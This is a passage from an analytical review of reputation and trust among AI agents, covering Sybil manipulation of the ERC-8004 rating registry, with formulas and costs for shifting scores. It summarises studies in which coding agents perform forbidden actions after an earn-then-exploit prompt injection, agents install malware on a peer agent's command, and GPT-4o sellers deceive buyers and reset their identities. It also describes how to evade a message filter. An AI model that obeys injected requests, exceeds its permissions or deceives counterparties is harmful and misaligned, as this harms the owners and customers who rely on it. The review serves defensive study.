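
Honest entries can therefore open the catalogue by accident. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures, typically around 1,600. If a supplier has ten poor ratings averaging 50 and somebody adds a revenue figure of 1,600, the supplier's average rises to 191.

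Scores also differed between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but the same agents' scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. A strong correlation was unlikely because scores on BNB Smart Chain varied so little. Even so, a service agent that required a score of 90 would admit or reject some suppliers depending on which chain it checked.

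### How many ratings it takes to move an average

Suppose a supplier has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to move the mean to a target *t*. The existing ratings add up to *nm*. After one more rating, *v*, the mean is (*nm* + *v*) / (*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

With ten ratings averaging 85 and a target of 90, *v* is 990 − 850 = 140. One rating of 140 gives the supplier write access, and one of −850 would reduce its average to zero. A long record offers no protection, because the attacker can choose a larger number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

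The service agent can prevent this by capping values at some maximum *c*. The attacker then needs *k* ratings of *c*, where

*k* ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*c* − *t*)

With a cap of 100, the supplier in the example needs 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 ratings of 100. They could all come from one wallet, since the registry doesn't limit how often a reviewer can rate the same agent. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

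The number of ratings an attacker needs to change a supplier's score grows in proportion to the length of its record, but each rating is so cheap that this hardly matters. Raising a supplier with 1,000 ratings from 85 to 90 takes 500 more, which together cost $1.35 on Base or $27.50 on Ethereum at the median fees.

Lowering a rival's score takes even fewer ratings, because at this threshold one bad rating again offsets nine good ones. A supplier with ten ratings averaging 95 would fall to 86 after one zero and lose its write access.

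Most agents in the registry had only a few ratings. Xiong and colleagues looked at ratings that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated that one more rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's score on each chain to 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer. The median cost of manipulating a score was therefore the fee for one rating, which was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. An attacker who used a new wallet would also have to pay a small fee to fund it.

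### Choosing which reviewers to count

These attacks work only if the service agent counts the attacker's ratings. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the raw mean was never meant to be a trust signal under the standard. Callers are supposed to select reviewers, filter by tag and leave complex scoring to other services. If the service agent counts only ratings from three reviewers it already trusts, a stranger's rating of 140 has no effect.

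They say these defences don't yet work. The services that were supposed to assess reviewers had not emerged, the tags had no agreed meaning, and any outside service would have to start from the same unsupported ratings. Some outside scoring does exist; Helixa, for example, ignores the raw mean and computes its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only the agents that consult it.

To select reviewers, the service agent must also judge witnesses again when it knows nobody in the market. Reviewers must be identifiable too, which reduces their privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, points out that anyone can list all the ratings a given client has left for an agent and may be able to infer the client's trading patterns. Quicknode (2026) warns that a thief who steals a trusted reviewer's key can publish ratings from that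 reviewer's address.

### Ratings without evidence of a dealing

Reviewers can attach proof of payment or name the task that the agent performed, but hardly any did, and none did on BNB Smart Chain. To find out whether reviewers had paid agents without saying so, Xiong and colleagues looked at payments on Base in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. They found that 93.8 per cent of reviewers there had never sent a USDC payment of the type used by x402, a common protocol for payments between agents, and that these reviewers had written 94.9 per cent of the ratings.

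Some of those ratings may still be real, because a client might have used a free service, paid in another currency, or paid from one wallet and left its rating from another. But 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no registration file, so a client could not have found their services through the registry, and it seems unlikely that so many of them had real customers.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of the registry, found that most feedback came from ordinary wallets rather than registered agents, and that agents rarely rated one another.

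### Does a shared funder identify a Sybil?

A new wallet usually needs money for fees before it can write to the blockchain, so Xiong and colleagues traced who had first funded each reviewer. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, their rule puts B and C in the same group. It also joins groups on different chains if the same address funded them. The rule flagged most reviewers on all three chains, and removing their ratings left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings.

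The rule can wrongly group strangers as accomplices. It ignores funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges commonly pay out withdrawals from ordinary wallets, and the study describes no filter for exchange wallets. Two people who bought their first ether (Ethereum's currency) on the same exchange could therefore end up in one group.

If a platform funded the wallets it set up for its users, all the users who left ratings would look like one attacker. The study shows that platforms do act on behalf of many users. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

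Only 770 ratings on Base had proof of payment, and flagged reviewers had written 713 of them. Yet 668 of the 770 cited a real payment into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol, so at least 600 or so of these must have come from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof is weak evidence that a rating is genuine, since reviewers can enter anything they like. But the flagging rule may also have flagged paying customers whose wallets had a common funder. The figures can't distinguish these customers from an attacker who paid its own agents or copied the details of somebody else's payment.

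Other evidence of coordination is stronger. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets, and each gave ten agents a rating of 100. Only one of the wallets made any transactions afterward. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to behave this way. But the operator had funded the wallets through a smart contract, so the shared-funder rule alone would not have linked them. An attacker could also avoid detection by funding its wallets from several exchanges.

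Coordinated ratings aren't always fraudulent. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers who shared a funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on the chain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, which would not help anyone reach a threshold of 90. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points. An automated testing service could leave such a record, and under the earlier draft, "watch towers" were expected to rate agents repeatedly.

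The pattern on Ethereum looks more like ballot stuffing. Nine wallets with a common funder gave three agents 90 ratings, 89 per cent of which were scores of 100. Flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings. The increase was 15.9 points among those with a valid file and a declared service, the agents that clients are most likely to choose.

The flagged shares therefore measure common funding, and the flagged reviewers include an unknown number of honest ones. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a proposal for payment limits in such markets, more cautiously calls the groups "candidate" campaigns. But the ratings would be a weak basis for trust even if every reviewer were honest. Ten addresses had written 34 per cent of the 911,582 ratings in ASPERN's later count, and 92 per cent of rated agents had only one reviewer.

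### What an attacker could gain

Xiong and colleagues estimated what was at stake from the payments that agents on Base had received, which had a median of $0.70 per agent and a mean of $16.74. They point out that the median is 259 times the cost of manipulating a score. The ratio is large mainly because that cost is so small, and an attacker who took over all of the median agent's past business would have earned only 70 cents.

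The estimate covers only agents with at least one payment the researchers could trace to them. It leaves out payments made through escrow or into wallets that several agents shared, so some agents earned more than it shows. But an agent's total receipts overstate the gain from manipulation, because a higher score might bring in only a little extra business.

Mass manipulation was cheap enough to need little motive. At the median fees, writing all 155,300 ratings would have cost about $620.

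Even a score of 100 helps an attacker only if someone acts on it. The study doesn't examine whether any agent paid a counterparty, chose it as a partner or gave it access because of a manipulated score. Xiong and colleagues leave such effects to later research. Singh writes that real systems already read the registry, but doesn't say that they grant permissions based on its ratings.

### Proposed repairs

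Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

- Define one test of whether an agent is live, hide agents that fail it from search, and attach no reputation to them.
- Give every tag a unit, a range and a direction, and define one tag for overall ratings.
- Replace the plain mean with a median or a trimmed mean, cap values, and limit each reviewer's influence.
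- Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least count ratings with and without evidence separately.
- Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, through deposits that reviewers can lose or by weighting ratings by payments.
- Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

They have not built or tested these changes. Defining the tags would make scores comparable with little effort, and some implementations already restrict scores to between 0 and 100. Using the median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the result, since an attacker would need roughly as many false ratings as there are honest ones. But the average rated agent on Ethereum has only two ratings, so an attacker could outnumber them with three false ones for about 17 cents.

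Requiring proof of payment would make it harder to fake transactions, but an attacker can pay its own agent, rate it and lose only the fees. Weighting ratings by payments has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues also suggest checking that the payment reached the rated agent's registered wallet. All 668 escrow payments would fail this check, because the marketplace holds the money first and then pays it out to a different address. Unless the check followed payments through escrow, it would reject most of the evidence that reviewers now provide.

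Deposits would again need a judge, this time to decide which ratings are false. A cap for each funder would limit simple Sybil attacks but would also make all customers of a large exchange share one allowance. Verified identities would avoid that problem.

### The standard since May 2026

According to Singh, ERC-8004 was still a draft on 9 September 2026. Its registry still let any address rate an agent and computed no official score. Two related drafts followed in October. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes them as rules for group decisions and for links between agent listings and blockchain records. Neither draft addresses how to score ratings.

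The validation registry was not part of the official release on the main networks either. According to Singh, its developers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in trusted execution environments, secure hardware that can prove which code it ran. The peaq blockchain, which has its own version of the standard, lists a validation registry on its test network.

With a working validation registry, the service agent could request a check of a supplier's corrections instead of relying on reviewers' opinions of the supplier. But in the earlier draft, the agent whose work needs checking chooses the validator. An attacker could choose an accomplice, so the service agent would still have to decide which validators to trust.

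## Do AI agents give access to parties that have been helpful?

AI agents are more likely to perform a forbidden action for a party that has helped them, although much of the effect depends on how that party presents its request. The most direct evidence comes from *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents, language-model programs that can browse the web, run commands and operate company software. A website gave the agents five pieces of advice that worked, then asked for something outside their task. On average, the attack succeeded in 71.4 per cent of the test settings.

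In each of these agents, the language model determined how much the website's past help counted, without using a trust score or an access threshold.

### Five useful pages and a request

Xu and colleagues built 56 simulated company settings by combining eight kinds of work, such as procurement, IT operations and staff identity management, with seven forbidden actions. The forbidden actions were granting a permission, disclosing data, running untrusted code, changing critical records, weakening a protection, making a statement to outsiders on the company's behalf, and permanently deleting data.

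In each setting, the agent received an ordinary task, searched for guidance and found the attacker's website. The first five pages gave correct help, which the agent could check by, for example, seeing whether an installation succeeded or a connection test passed. The sixth page presented the forbidden action as the next step.

In one setting, the agent had to connect two company systems. A website supplied a working connector and helped the agent install and test it. The connector delivered all three required events, which completed the task. The site's sixth page then included a request to load an extra package of rules. The agent loaded the package and restarted the affected jobs, which let the attacker's code run in the part of the system that handles orders.

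An attack counted as successful only if the company's server recorded the forbidden change, whatever the agent reported. The agent could complete every task without that change. Codex with GPT-5.5 made the change in 48 of the 56 settings (85.7 per cent), ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash in 38 (67.9 per cent) and QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus in 34 (60.7 per cent). When the website offered help but made no request, none of the agents made the change.

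Under the beta formula, five good outcomes would give the website a score of 0.86. The catalogue's rule would still have sent the website's corrections to a person for review.

### What the help added

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Codex and ZCode with zero, one, three and five pieces of help. They also gave the same amounts of help before two existing prompt injection attacks, which plant an instruction in material that the agent reads. EIA fits the instruction to the surrounding page, while EVA repeatedly rewrites the instruction based on what has worked. The table gives the percentage of settings in which each attack succeeded.

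| Attack | Codex, no help | Codex, five pieces | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-exploit | 25.0 | 85.7 | 37.5 | 67.9 |
| EIA | 23.2 | 32.1 | 25.0 | 55.4 |
| EVA | 14.3 | 32.1 | 25.0 | 51.8 |

Helping ZCode five times raised the success rate of the earn-then-exploit attack by 30 percentage points, EIA by 30 and EVA by 27. The similar increases across three differently written requests suggest that the help made ZCode more compliant in general. On Codex, the same help raised the success rate of the earn-then-exploit attack by 61 points, but EIA by only 9 and EVA by 18. Past help made Codex much more compliant only when the request looked like a continuation of the task.

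Even a website with no record of past help obtained the forbidden action in 14 settings on Codex and 21 on ZCode. A defence that looked only for betrayal after good conduct would miss these cases.

The help also explains part of the earn-then-exploit attack's lead over other attacks. In the main experiment, four prompt-injection attacks succeeded 20 to 32 per cent of the time on average, but none of them came with help. On ZCode, the earn-then-exploit attack with help was 43 points ahead of EIA without it. When both came with five pieces of help, the gap fell to 12.5 points.

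### Was it trust?

The final page used five kinds of pressure or reassurance. Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time while keeping all the help.

| Element removed | Success on Codex (%) | Success on ZCode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 67.9 |
| False claim that a policy requires the action | 12.5 | 41.0 |
| Offer of a shorter route | 27.0 | 54.0 |
| Warning of a loss | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| Deadline | 21.0 | 48.0 |
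| Official-looking branding | 29.0 | 43.0 |

Codex performed the forbidden action in only 7 settings when the website had given it five pieces of help but made no policy claim. It did so in 14 when the website made the policy claim but had given no help, although this difference could be due to chance. If the website's past help had made Codex generally willing to do what it asked, the website should not have needed to invent a policy.

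The help may still have mattered, because Xu and colleagues report no test that omitted both the help and the policy claim. If Codex had complied in one setting of such a test, five pieces of help would still have made compliance seven times as frequent.

The results also don't show how much each element contributed on its own. On Codex, the five separate losses add up to 321 percentage points, although the full attack could lose at most 85.7. Each element must therefore have worked mainly in combination with the others, and the same is probably true of the help.

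The website's help also did more than establish a record of being helpful. After five pages, the agent had installed the website's software, so a request to change its settings made more sense than it would have to an agent that had never used the software. The agent had also followed five instructions in a row and may simply have continued with the sixth.

An experiment could separate trust in the source from this momentum by having one website give the help and an unfamiliar second website make the final request. If the attack still succeeded as often, trust in the first website could not explain its success. Another useful comparison would be five pages of the same length whose advice failed the agent's checks.

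The choice of defence would depend on whether the agent trusts a particular source or is acting on momentum. If it trusts the source, its owner can limit what any one source may obtain. But if momentum is the cause, an attacker could let an honest website provide the help and supply only the last page. Xu and colleagues claim only that the agents showed trust-like behaviour. Their proposed defence does not depend on the answer, because it checks who authorised an action regardless of how helpful its source has been.

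### How far the success rates apply

Each agent had up to two attempts at a setting, and one success was enough. Suppose that the attack had the same chance *q* of succeeding in every setting and that the attempts were independent. Then

1 − (1 − *q*)² = 0.714

and *q* is about 0.47. If the attack instead always worked in some settings and never in others, a second attempt would add nothing, and the rate for a single attempt would be the full 71 per cent. The true average for one attempt therefore probably lies between 47 and 71 per cent.

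The attacker also had to tailor each website to a particular company task. It needed to know the workflow, what the agent would search for, an optional feature of the company's software, a claim the agent couldn't check and an authority the agent would respect. An outsider might guess much of this for widely used software, but not for an unusual internal system.

The attacks took place on a closed network with its own search engine. To test whether agents would reach such pages on the real web, Xu and colleagues published only the harmless help pages there. ZCode found the right page in 46 of the 56 tasks and followed it in 43. In the ten tasks where it didn't find the page, pages with similar titles ranked higher. In the three where it found the page but didn't follow it, ZCode declined outside advice because the task concerned internal company systems. The test shows that agents can find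 and use an attacker's help on the public web, but it doesn't show that the final request would succeed there.

Newer models were not always safer. ZCode performed the forbidden action in 25.0 per cent of settings with the older GLM-5.1 and in 67.9 per cent with GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older model checking more before it acts.

The paper is a preprint, and its breakdown by type of action contradicts itself. It reports that requests to make statements to outsiders in the company's name succeeded in all 24 tests, eight for each agent, but then describes ZCode and QwenCode as resisting most such requests. The counts by type of action are consistent with the overall total, so the mistake is probably in the description.

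### Tools that behave well until the last call

A counterparty can also build credibility through a tool it supplies. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) created 1,970 test episodes from tasks in existing test suites. Each episode contains three trial calls to a tool and a proposed final call, which a safeguard must allow or reject. The malicious version of a tool does harm only if the settings of the final call meet a hidden condition. The matching harmless version has the same task and the tool looks the same, but the final call includes a protection that the malicious version lacks, such as a review step.

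The table shows how often various safeguards made each kind of mistake. VISTA-Guard, Yan and colleagues' own design, counts the warnings, mismatches and other anomalies in the trial calls, adds information about the final call, and passes both to a language model trained on other episodes from the same collection.

| Safeguard | Malicious calls allowed (%) | Harmless calls rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
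| ToolShield | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GuardAgent | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| General language-model judge | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with the full record | 22.2 | 80.4 |
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| VISTA-Guard with Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 18.8 |
| The same Llama model, trial calls only | 12.8 | 41.1 |
| The same Llama model, final call only | 4.5 | 89.0 |

Three existing approaches allowed every malicious call. GPT-5.4 appeared more careful, but it rejected harmless calls slightly more often than malicious ones. ToolShield's failure seems specific to this attack, because it allowed only 8.3 per cent of malicious calls in episodes from two other test collections.

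These results do not measure whether good service makes an agent more compliant, because the safeguards judged recorded episodes and the main comparison gave every tool three trial calls. A test of earned trust would vary the amount of good service before the same final call and measure whether the acting agent accepted that call more often after more good service.

Yan and colleagues varied the number of trial calls in a smaller test of 170 episodes and found that more experience of a tool made GPT-5.4 more suspicious. The model allowed everything after one or two trial calls. After three, it blocked 56 per cent of malicious final calls and rejected 29 per cent of harmless ones. Its overall performance was best after six.

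This is probably because the tools left clues. In one example, two of the three trial calls reported a checksum mismatch, a sign that data had changed unexpectedly. A patient attacker could supply a tool that worked perfectly until the final call. A safeguard would then have little evidence except that call, and the Llama model given only the final call rejected 89 per cent of harmless calls.

### Friendly conversation and later persuasion

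In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) studied whether a friendly relationship makes one model easier for another to persuade. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, with two copies of the same model talking to each other. In some conversations, the copies first exchanged three rounds of small talk or were given a pre-written friendly conversation. In others, instructions in the listener's system prompt described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration.

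The speaker then tried to change the listener's answers to 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. For each question and model, the argument was identical in every condition. Without trust-building, the argument changed between 36 and 78 per cent of the yes-or-no answers, depending on the model. Buyl and colleagues report that every method of building trust increased persuasion, and that small talk combined with a description of the relationship generally worked best.

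The arguments stayed the same, so better reasoning can't explain the increase. But the listener based its trust on friendly words or a claim about the past, without receiving any help it could check, so the experiment tested rapport rather than a record of good conduct. The comparison condition also had no earlier conversation, so part of the effect of small talk may have come from having any earlier conversation, whatever the topic.

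The models also answered an 18-item questionnaire about how much they trusted their partner. DeepSeek's answers hardly changed after the trust-building, although small talk made the model much easier to persuade. Across methods, questionnaire scores had either little correlation with persuasion or a strong negative one. So the catalogue's owners could not find out how vulnerable the service agent was by asking it how much it trusted a supplier.

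Changing an opinion is also different from granting access. In a third test, the listener could give part of a budget to its partner, who would receive a multiple of that amount and could return some of it. When the budgets were large, trust-building made DeepSeek give less. Trust-building could therefore make a model easier to persuade but more careful with money. Granting write access to a catalogue may be more like giving money than like changing an opinion about a politician.

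### Commands from another agent

Some agents obey other agents without any record or friendly conversation. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 language models install malware through three routes:

- *User:* the instruction came directly from the person using the agent, and 17 models carried it out.
- *Document:* the instruction was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved while answering a harmless question, and 15 models carried it out.
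- *Peer agent:* an agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent with access to the computer, and all 18 models carried it out.

The increase to 18 comes from three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had resisted the document but not the user, while Llama 4 had resisted both. The other 15 were already vulnerable to both, so they provide no evidence that a peer's request was more effective.

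Lupinacci and colleagues also counted a model as vulnerable after a single installation, even though they tried six versions of the instruction up to three times each. A model that refused almost every time would therefore get the same result as one that never refused. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the counts may not apply to current ones.

A peer's command also differed from a user's in ways other than its source. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions and return the results. The first agent passed on the bare command, without the persuasion that might have aroused suspicion in the other tests. The results therefore fit deference to an assigned role better than trust in a particular agent. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to keep the second agent's message and duties the same and change only the description of the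 sender.

Buyl and colleagues found that telling a model it was talking to another AI had much less effect than describing a specific relationship. This is some evidence that models don't trust other AIs simply because they are AIs. An agent may obey a peer because the system's designer gave it a role that requires obedience, even if being called an "agent" gives the peer no special authority.

In the test with a direct instruction from the user, five models identified the command as malicious but still carried it out. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. If so, improving an agent's judgement of counterparties would protect it only if the agent also acted on that judgement.

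A supplier with a low score might be unable to write to the catalogue directly, but it could gain access indirectly by putting an instruction in a document that another of the owner's agents reads. If that agent passes the instruction to the service agent, the supplier's request appears to come from the agent that passed it on.

### Trust scores inside a team of agents

One remedy is to score the messages that agents send one another. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes A-Trust, which scores a message based on how a language model processes it. The method checks for factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing.

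The method uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that control how much each piece of text influences the next step. The weights come from many parallel units called heads, arranged in layers. For a message of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), let α₁ to αₙ be the weights that one head gives them. A-Trust combines them into a geometric mean:

attention to the message = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/*n*)

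It then averages this value across the layers. He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so every message becomes a list of 32 numbers, one for each head position. Six simple statistical models turn this list into six probabilities, one for each kind of fault. He and colleagues trained them on more than 20,000 labelled messages, in which each faulty message had only one kind of fault.

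The system blocks a message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold. Each threshold maximises the rate of correct decisions minus the rate of mistakes, which gives equal weight to a missed fault and a wrongly blocked message. Equal weighting would not suit the catalogue if a wrong block caused a delay of a few minutes and a false price cost 10,000 euros.

Factual errors were the hardest to judge. On the labelled messages, the chosen threshold caught 91 per cent of factual errors but also flagged 33 per cent of messages without one. The system therefore sends uncertain cases to another model that can search the web. This may help with public facts, but it can't confirm whether a supplier's private price list is correct.

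He and colleagues tested the filter in teams of agents that answered questions, solved mathematical problems and wrote code. In most tests, it caught 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages. It also flagged 7 to 10 per cent of messages from queries that the team had answered correctly without an attack.

One attack rewrote messages between agents to make the team refuse its task. In a fully connected team of four agents answering physics questions, a filter reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6 to 23.5 per cent. Against another attack, which inserted errors into an agent's messages, the filter reduced the team's error rate from 74.5 to 49.1 per cent. The team's error rate was 39.6 per cent even with no attack and no filter, so it would probably have made most of the remaining errors anyway.

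The filter also did better than asking GPT-4o to rate each message. He and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between a model's internal attention and its stated ratings. But the attention weights came from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the filter had the advantage of training on labelled examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a single model detected faults that it left out of its ratings.

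### An agent that behaves well during scoring

The system also keeps a record for each agent. It counts the share of an agent's messages that the filter flagged over the last 20 queries and removes the agent if the share exceeds 80 per cent:

remove the agent if flagged messages / all messages > 0.8

In the experiments, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. Together with the filter, it cut the refusal attack's success rate against the physics team to 1.4 per cent. But the attackers in these tests misbehaved persistently. He et al. argue that the filter and the record would expose an agent that behaves well first and attacks later, but they did not test one.

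Suppose that an agent sends one message per query and that the filter flags 85 per cent of malicious messages and 8 per cent of honest ones, in line with the reported detection rates. An agent that attacks in every other message would be flagged about nine times in 20 messages, far below the 17 flags needed for removal. It could continue almost indefinitely, although the filter would block most of its attacks.

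Now suppose that an agent sends 20 honest messages without a false alarm and then attacks every time. It can send 16 malicious messages before its removal becomes possible. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of those messages gets through is

1 − 0.85¹⁶ = 0.93

If one false price is enough for the attacker, the record will probably act too late.

However, the agent gains little from behaving honestly first. The rule takes effect only after 20 queries, so an agent that attacks from the start can send 20 malicious messages before it faces removal. The filter also applies the same thresholds to every message regardless of the sender's record, whereas in the catalogue, good conduct earns the right to skip review. A-Trust resists delayed betrayal because a good record earns no such privileges. The records it keeps mainly limit how long a persistent attacker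 can stay.

Counting flags as bad outcomes in the beta formula would bring the problem back. An honest agent with 8 per cent of its messages wrongly flagged would settle at a score of 0.92, just enough for write access. An attacker could reach 0.9 in the same way, and if the service agent then stopped filtering its messages, the next malicious one would certainly get through.

He and colleagues consider it unrealistic that attackers could adjust their messages to avoid detection, because outsiders can't see the filter's scores. But an attacker could build a close copy of the filter and test messages on it in private, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and the researchers have released their code and training messages. The 85 per cent detection rate applies to attacks written without such a copy, so a message tested beforehand might have a much better chance of getting through.

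The six kinds of fault also leave out authorization. A supplier might send a polite, relevant, well-written request, with no false statements, for permission to change every price in the catalogue. The filter would have no reason to block the request, although the supplier has no right to that permission.

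## Do AI agents manipulate trust themselves?

AI agents sometimes manipulate trust without being told to. In a simulated market, agents built on an older model misled buyers and dropped identities that had bad ratings. In July 2026, an agent on a newer model invented several people to vouch for its malicious code. In both cases, the people running the agents had given them a goal that deception could help achieve.

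### A market of language-model traders

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all language models, trade for ten rounds. Each seller decides whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings but discover the true quality only after paying. They then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the rest of the market sees after a delay.

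Prices in the market are fixed. High-quality goods cost $4 to make, sell for $8 and are worth $12 to a buyer. Low-quality goods cost $2 to make, sell for $3 and are worth $4 to a buyer. A seller therefore earns $4 on an honest high-quality sale and $1 on an honest low-quality sale, but $6 by selling a low-quality good as a high-quality one. The buyer then pays $8 for something worth $4.

All the traders ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often agents in late 2026 would cheat.

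### What the sellers answered

In every round, the researchers asked each seller five hypothetical questions, each about a different weakness that Kerr and Cohen had described. Each question offered an exploitative answer and a compliant one. The sellers' memories didn't include these exchanges, so the questions could not influence later trading. The table gives the average share of exploitative answers in a market with ratings alone.

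| Weakness | Exploitative answer | Share choosing it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in the last round, just before the market closes | 100.0 |
| Re-entry | Reset one's identity to clear many negative reviews | 63.4 |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing about the seller | 43.4 |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly, perhaps to use it later | 23.2 |
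| Reputation lag | Act dishonestly before the ratings catch up | 16.2 |

Lei and colleagues interpret this pattern as rational exploitation, concentrated where cheating is least likely to have consequences for the seller. But the wording of the questions may explain much of it. Sellers were instructed to pursue only profit, and the exit question told them to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations, so low quality was the correct choice under the conditions they were given.

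In the re-entry question, every seller, including honest ones, read that it had collected many negative reviews through fraud. The value-imbalance question was about cutting prices, which sellers in this market couldn't do and which isn't dishonest in itself. Only the reputation-lag question had the word "dishonestly" in its exploitative answer, and sellers chose that answer least often. The percentages therefore don't show which weakness an agent would be most likely to exploit.

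### What the sellers did

The sellers' conduct is better evidence than their answers. On average, 26.2 per cent of the units they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. They also re-entered the market with a new reputation 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller.

The sellers chose these tactics from options they were given, so the experiment doesn't show that the sellers would have invented them. Lei and colleagues call this exploitation autonomous, and no instruction told a seller to cheat. But the instructions emphasised that sellers could advertise any quality regardless of what they made, used the profit from a false listing as a worked example, and listed an action for refreshing a brand's reputation.

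The sellers also cheated much less than their objective required. In these runs, buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller could earn $54 by making nine low-quality units and advertising them as high-quality, but only $16 by making four high-quality units and advertising them honestly. According to Lei and colleagues' analysis, a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every unit from the first round.

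The sellers may have shown restraint because they were told in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers. GPT-4o may also have been reluctant to deceive, regardless of profit. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also couldn't test whether sellers would profit from building a reputation and then abusing it, because ratings had no effect on sales.

Sellers seem to have thought about the end of the market. Lei and colleagues sorted the sellers' written reasoning by topic and found that, for false listings, deception became a much more common topic in rounds 8 to 10. This fits the answers to the exit question, but it measures what the sellers wrote about, not how many false listings they made in those rounds.

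### Staking money on a claim

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to their goods, which means staking money on the advertised quality. A buyer who receives worse goods than advertised can pay $1 to challenge the warrant. If the challenge succeeds, the buyer receives the stake. The seller's profit on a unit is

profit = *P*(advertised quality) − *C*(true quality) − *δ* × *E*(advertised quality)

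where *P* is the price, *C* the production cost and *E* the stake. The value of *δ* is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the warrant and 0 otherwise.

The stake on a high-quality claim is $8. Without a warrant, a seller that passes off low quality as high earns $6 (8 − 2), more than the honest profit of $4. With a warrant and a successful challenge, the seller loses $2 (8 − 2 − 8 = −2), and the cheated buyer gains $3 instead of losing $4.

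A stake also deters sellers that reputation can't. A seller that lies loses its stake in the same round, so it gains nothing by leaving the market afterwards or returning under a new name. An honest seller gets its stake back.

When warrants were available, false listings fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from 13 to 3 per cent of sales. The sellers' combined profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 and the buyers' combined gain from $776 to $1,485. Warrants also reduced cheating in an earlier experiment, cited by Lei and colleagues, with language-model sellers and human buyers.

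Each version had only five runs, and the number of false listings under ratings alone varied widely between them. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is not. In the runs that included the hypothetical questions, sellers in a ratings-only market made 131.6 false listings, almost three times as many as the 45.8 in this comparison.

Lei and colleagues then posted alarming notices on a channel the sellers shared. One announced higher platform fees, another reported price cuts by competitors, and the third demanded an urgent loan payment. The table gives the average number of false listings per run.

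| Notice to sellers | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Urgent debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Sellers under ratings alone cheated far less with a notice than without one, which is unexpected if financial pressure encourages fraud. The shared channel may explain the difference, because Lei and colleagues write in their main text that sellers did not communicate in the runs without notices. Their appendix is inconsistent on this point, so comparing the columns is safer than comparing the rows.

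Warrants made no clear difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that thinner margins make honesty less attractive. However, the notice did not change any actual prices or costs in the market, so any such effect must have come from what the sellers read.

### Who checks, and who complains

A warrant deters cheating only if buyers recognise false claims and challenge them. If a buyer successfully challenges a false warranted listing with probability *p*, the seller's expected profit from cheating is 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the honest profit of $4 when *p* is above 1/4.

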